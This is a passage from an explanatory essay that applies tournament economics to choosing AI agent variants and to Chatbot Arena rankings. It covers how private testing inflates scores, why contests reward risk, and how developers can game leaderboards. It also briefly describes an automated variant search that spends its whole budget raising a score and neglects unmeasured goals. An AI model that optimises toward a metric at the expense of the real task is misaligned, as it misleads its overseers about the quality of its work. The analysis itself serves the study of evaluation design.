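The left side is what a little more effort adds to the expected prize, and the right side is what it costs. Identical workers choose the same effort in equilibrium, so the density is g(0). If each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation e, the condition becomes

(W₁ − W₂) / (2e√π) = C′(μ)

If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, effort therefore rises with the gap between the prizes and falls with noise.

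Suppose two engineers each propose a variant, the team tests each variant on 1,000 conversations, and the winner gets an extra $10,000. The standard error is 1.55 points, so raising a variant's true score by one point is worth about $1,820 to its engineer. That value would rise to $3,640 with 4,000 conversations per variant and fall to $910 with 250. Small tests therefore overstate the results and also weaken the incentive to do careful work.

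More contestants also weaken the incentive. If K engineers compete for a single prize, one extra point raises an engineer's chance of winning by about κ(K) / (K × e), where κ(K) is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With 20 engineers, the extra point is worth only about $600 to each, because one person's effort rarely decides the outcome.

Lazear and Rosen show that for workers who don't mind risk, the right prize gap leads to the same efficient effort as paying for output directly. In the example with two engineers, $10,000 is the right gap if a point is worth $1,820 to the company. If the noise doubled, the gap would have to double too. The result requires some noise, because without it slightly more effort would decide the contest, and the engineers would keep outdoing each other until one preferred not to compete.

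Lazear and Rosen also find that when workers differ in ability, weak workers try to join firms meant for strong ones. Noisy comparisons of agents may attract weak vendors for a similar reason, since luck gives them a chance of winning.

### Which results apply to agents

The results about effort in tournament economics apply only to the engineers and vendors behind a configuration, because the configuration receives no prize and can't work harder to win one.

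A language model that writes new variants is an intermediate case. Its instructions or training direct it towards a higher score, so it can concentrate on whatever raises that score. But it doesn't weigh a bonus against the effort of earning it, so we have no reason to expect it to do less when the test is noisy.

The results about variance follow from the rule that the highest score wins, not from anyone's motives, so they apply to the configurations themselves.

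### Why contests reward risk

Suppose two entrants have the same average score, but one entrant's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the other's 3 points. The erratic entrant scores at least 3 points above its average 16% of the time, and the steady one 0.1% of the time. If only these two compete, each wins half the time. But against 19 steady rivals, the erratic entrant wins about 27% of the time, compared with an equal share of 5%. Even if its average is 1 point lower, it wins about 18% of the time, roughly four times as often as each steady rival.

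People who understand this can take more risk on purpose. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets the contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose both how hard they work and how variable their output is. Greater variability adds noise, so effort has less effect on who wins, and the contestants take a lot of risk and work little. To counter this, Hvide proposes giving the prize to the contestant closest to a moderately high target instead of the one with the highest output.

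Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) looked for such behavior among mutual fund managers in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*. Investors move money to the funds at the top of the yearly rankings, so a manager who is behind at mid-year has little to lose. In data on 334 funds from 1976 to 1991, funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility more than those ahead. But Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found no such pattern in daily returns and attributed the earlier result to biased estimates from monthly returns.

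A support agent has less room to be erratic. If conversations are independent and the metric is a resolution rate, all variants near 60% have the same standard error. A variant's score becomes more erratic if one error can affect many conversations, for example through a misleading note in shared memory or an unreliable outside service. One-week tests can also miss rare failures. A variant that fails badly one week in 50 but otherwise works well has a 98% chance of passing.

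Risk can also benefit a team searching for variants, because the team can discard the losing ones, whereas an employer has to accept the losing workers' output. The team therefore gains from bold proposals, as long as its test can identify the ones that worked. In the running example with 20 variants, tripling the spread of the true scores raises the winner's real lead from 1.0 to 5.0 points. Increasing the noise to 3 points instead lowers it to 0.6.

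### When an extreme score is a bad sign

In *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) model people of varying skill who play many rounds of a game. For some of them, a success in one round makes success in the next more likely, so early luck can compound. *A normative theory of luck* explains that exceptional success tends to occur where this reinforcement is strong, so the most successful players can be less skilled than those ranked just below them.

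The same can happen with agents if some variants have much noisier scores than others and the team doesn't know which. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point for half the variants and 5 points for the other half. The table shows what a variant's measured lead over the average then implies.

| Measured lead | Chance that the variant is a noisy one | Expected true lead |
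|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.22 |

A variant that measures 2 points above the average has a higher expected true lead than one that measures 5 points above it. A variant with little noise is very unlikely to measure 5 points ahead, so a lead that large is mainly evidence that the variant is noisy. For even larger measured leads, the expected true lead rises again, but slowly.

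This reversal happens only if some variants' scores are noisier than others. A team can check for this by comparing each variant's results from day to day, or by running several separate copies of each variant. It can then shrink the noisier scores more.

### Effort moves to what the metric counts

Engineers also decide which problems to work on. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If the cost of effort depends only on the total, the argument runs as follows:

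1. A bonus for the measured task makes an hour spent on it pay more than an hour spent on the other task.
2. The worker therefore moves all effort to the measured task.
3. With a fixed salary and no bonus, neither task pays more, so a worker who is willing to do some work anyway has no reason not to divide it as the employer asks.
4. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer does better without the bonus.

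Their best-known example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who then neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

An engineer whose bonus depends on the resolution rate earns nothing extra for an hour spent preventing rare but serious errors. Real engineers also care about their reputation and their users, so they are unlikely to shift all their effort to the metric. An automatic search will use its whole budget to raise the score unless the team adds other objectives.

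A poorly designed metric can reward work on the wrong part of a task. In June 2026, Arena, the public ranking site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, launched a ranking of agents based on signals from real sessions. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one signal originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the signal in September to cover every turn it could judge, and in October it fixed a similar flaw in a score for recovering from command-line errors. Under the old rules, a developer who wanted a high score had more reason to work on repairing errors than on preventing them, though Arena doesn't report that anyone did.

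### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's ranking of language models shows how companies behave in a real tournament. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds that users prefer the higher-scoring model's answer.

The site let companies test unreleased models under code names and publish only the version they chose. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. From the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that can read images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes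 name the wrong company.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena's ranking took second place. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public. Luck alone therefore doesn't explain the high rank, because Meta had also tuned the model to voters' preferences.

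### How much of the gain was luck

The dispute that followed was mainly about the size of the advantage. The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that private testing could add 100 points or more. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the paper's simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. LMArena's own simulation of identical models gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

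*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the reply, adds that the first simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. A company that tests different variants and publishes the best one may well be publishing a better model, and LMArena considers helping companies find that model part of a benchmark's job.

A later version of the paper separates the two effects. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the paper estimates that picking the best of 50 identical copies adds 17.7 points. That estimate uses an upper bound for the expected maximum. Using the exact value of κ(50), 2.25, gives 14 points, close to LMArena's 11.

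For variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper estimates a gain of about 56 points from testing 50 variants. The exact calculation gives 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck, so LMArena was right that most of such a gain is real. The revised main simulation shows a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten.

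Even a few points of luck matter when models are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model's answers beat those of the model in 20th place only 58% of the time. That is a lead of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average, so 11 to 14 points of luck are equal to about four or five places. Many ranks are uncertain even without selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* examined 394 leads of one model over the next on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 were too small to be statistically significant.

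*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test of two different versions of the researchers' own model, Aya-Vision-32B. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. The difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. A company that can enter only one version has to guess which one voters will prefer.

Some of the 43 points could still come from gaming, if the winning variant suits voters' tastes without giving better answers. LMArena's argument that testing helps companies find their best models therefore holds only as far as the votes reflect what users need.

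### Training on what voters ask

Private testing also gives companies data. When the researchers entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained models on different mixtures of data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU barely changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%.

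LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so one can't draw certain conclusions about human votes from the result. But the pattern fits Holmström and Milgrom's argument. Training aimed at one measure improved results close to that measure without improving or noticeably worsening results on the other test.

### Entering the same model twice

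Companies can benefit from luck even without private testing. Hays and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a company improves its chance of first place by publicly entering copies of the same model. Each copy gets its own votes, so the researchers compare it to an extra lottery ticket. A copy also changes the competition for everyone else, but this effect is small when there are many votes. The strategy helps if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) likewise argues that even an impartially run ranking can be manipulated if it relies on Bradley-Terry scores.

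Their remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company ranks a model above its copy, but the model scores 1052 and the copy 1069. Both then get 1052, so the company gains nothing from the copy's lucky score. A company that does anything other than enter each distinct model once can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models.

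An agent team could ask engineers to rank their own variants before a test. This would discourage them from submitting many near-copies, but it would also penalize an engineer who failed to predict which of their variants would do best. In simulations by Hays and colleagues, the method made the overall ranking more accurate even when companies ranked some of their own models wrongly. The result may not hold for prompt changes, because engineers may find small differences much harder to predict.

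### How the rules changed

LMArena denied favoring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the company that led the study. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 private tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

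*The Leaderboard Illusion* called for Arena to publish the scores of all tested variants and to limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows multiple private variants and states no limit. Arena shares the results privately with the company and then removes the anonymous model.

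Other rules did change. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, the site began keeping a public list of retired models in June 2025, and from July it promised to share all votes behind the public ranking. Since September 2025, it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in. LMArena had proposed this label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and would have required 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

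Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

Labelling a score "preliminary" warns readers but doesn't correct the score. If the votes used for selection still count, 3,000 new votes only halve the inflation, from 14 points to 7 in the example with 50 identical copies. Calculating the score from new votes alone would remove the inflation. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from July 1 onwards, though it gave no reason.

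A company choosing between agent vendors faces the same problem, because it can't see how many configurations each vendor tried on the sample tasks. It can require each vendor to submit a fixed version, and it can then test that version on new conversations and ignore the earlier scores.
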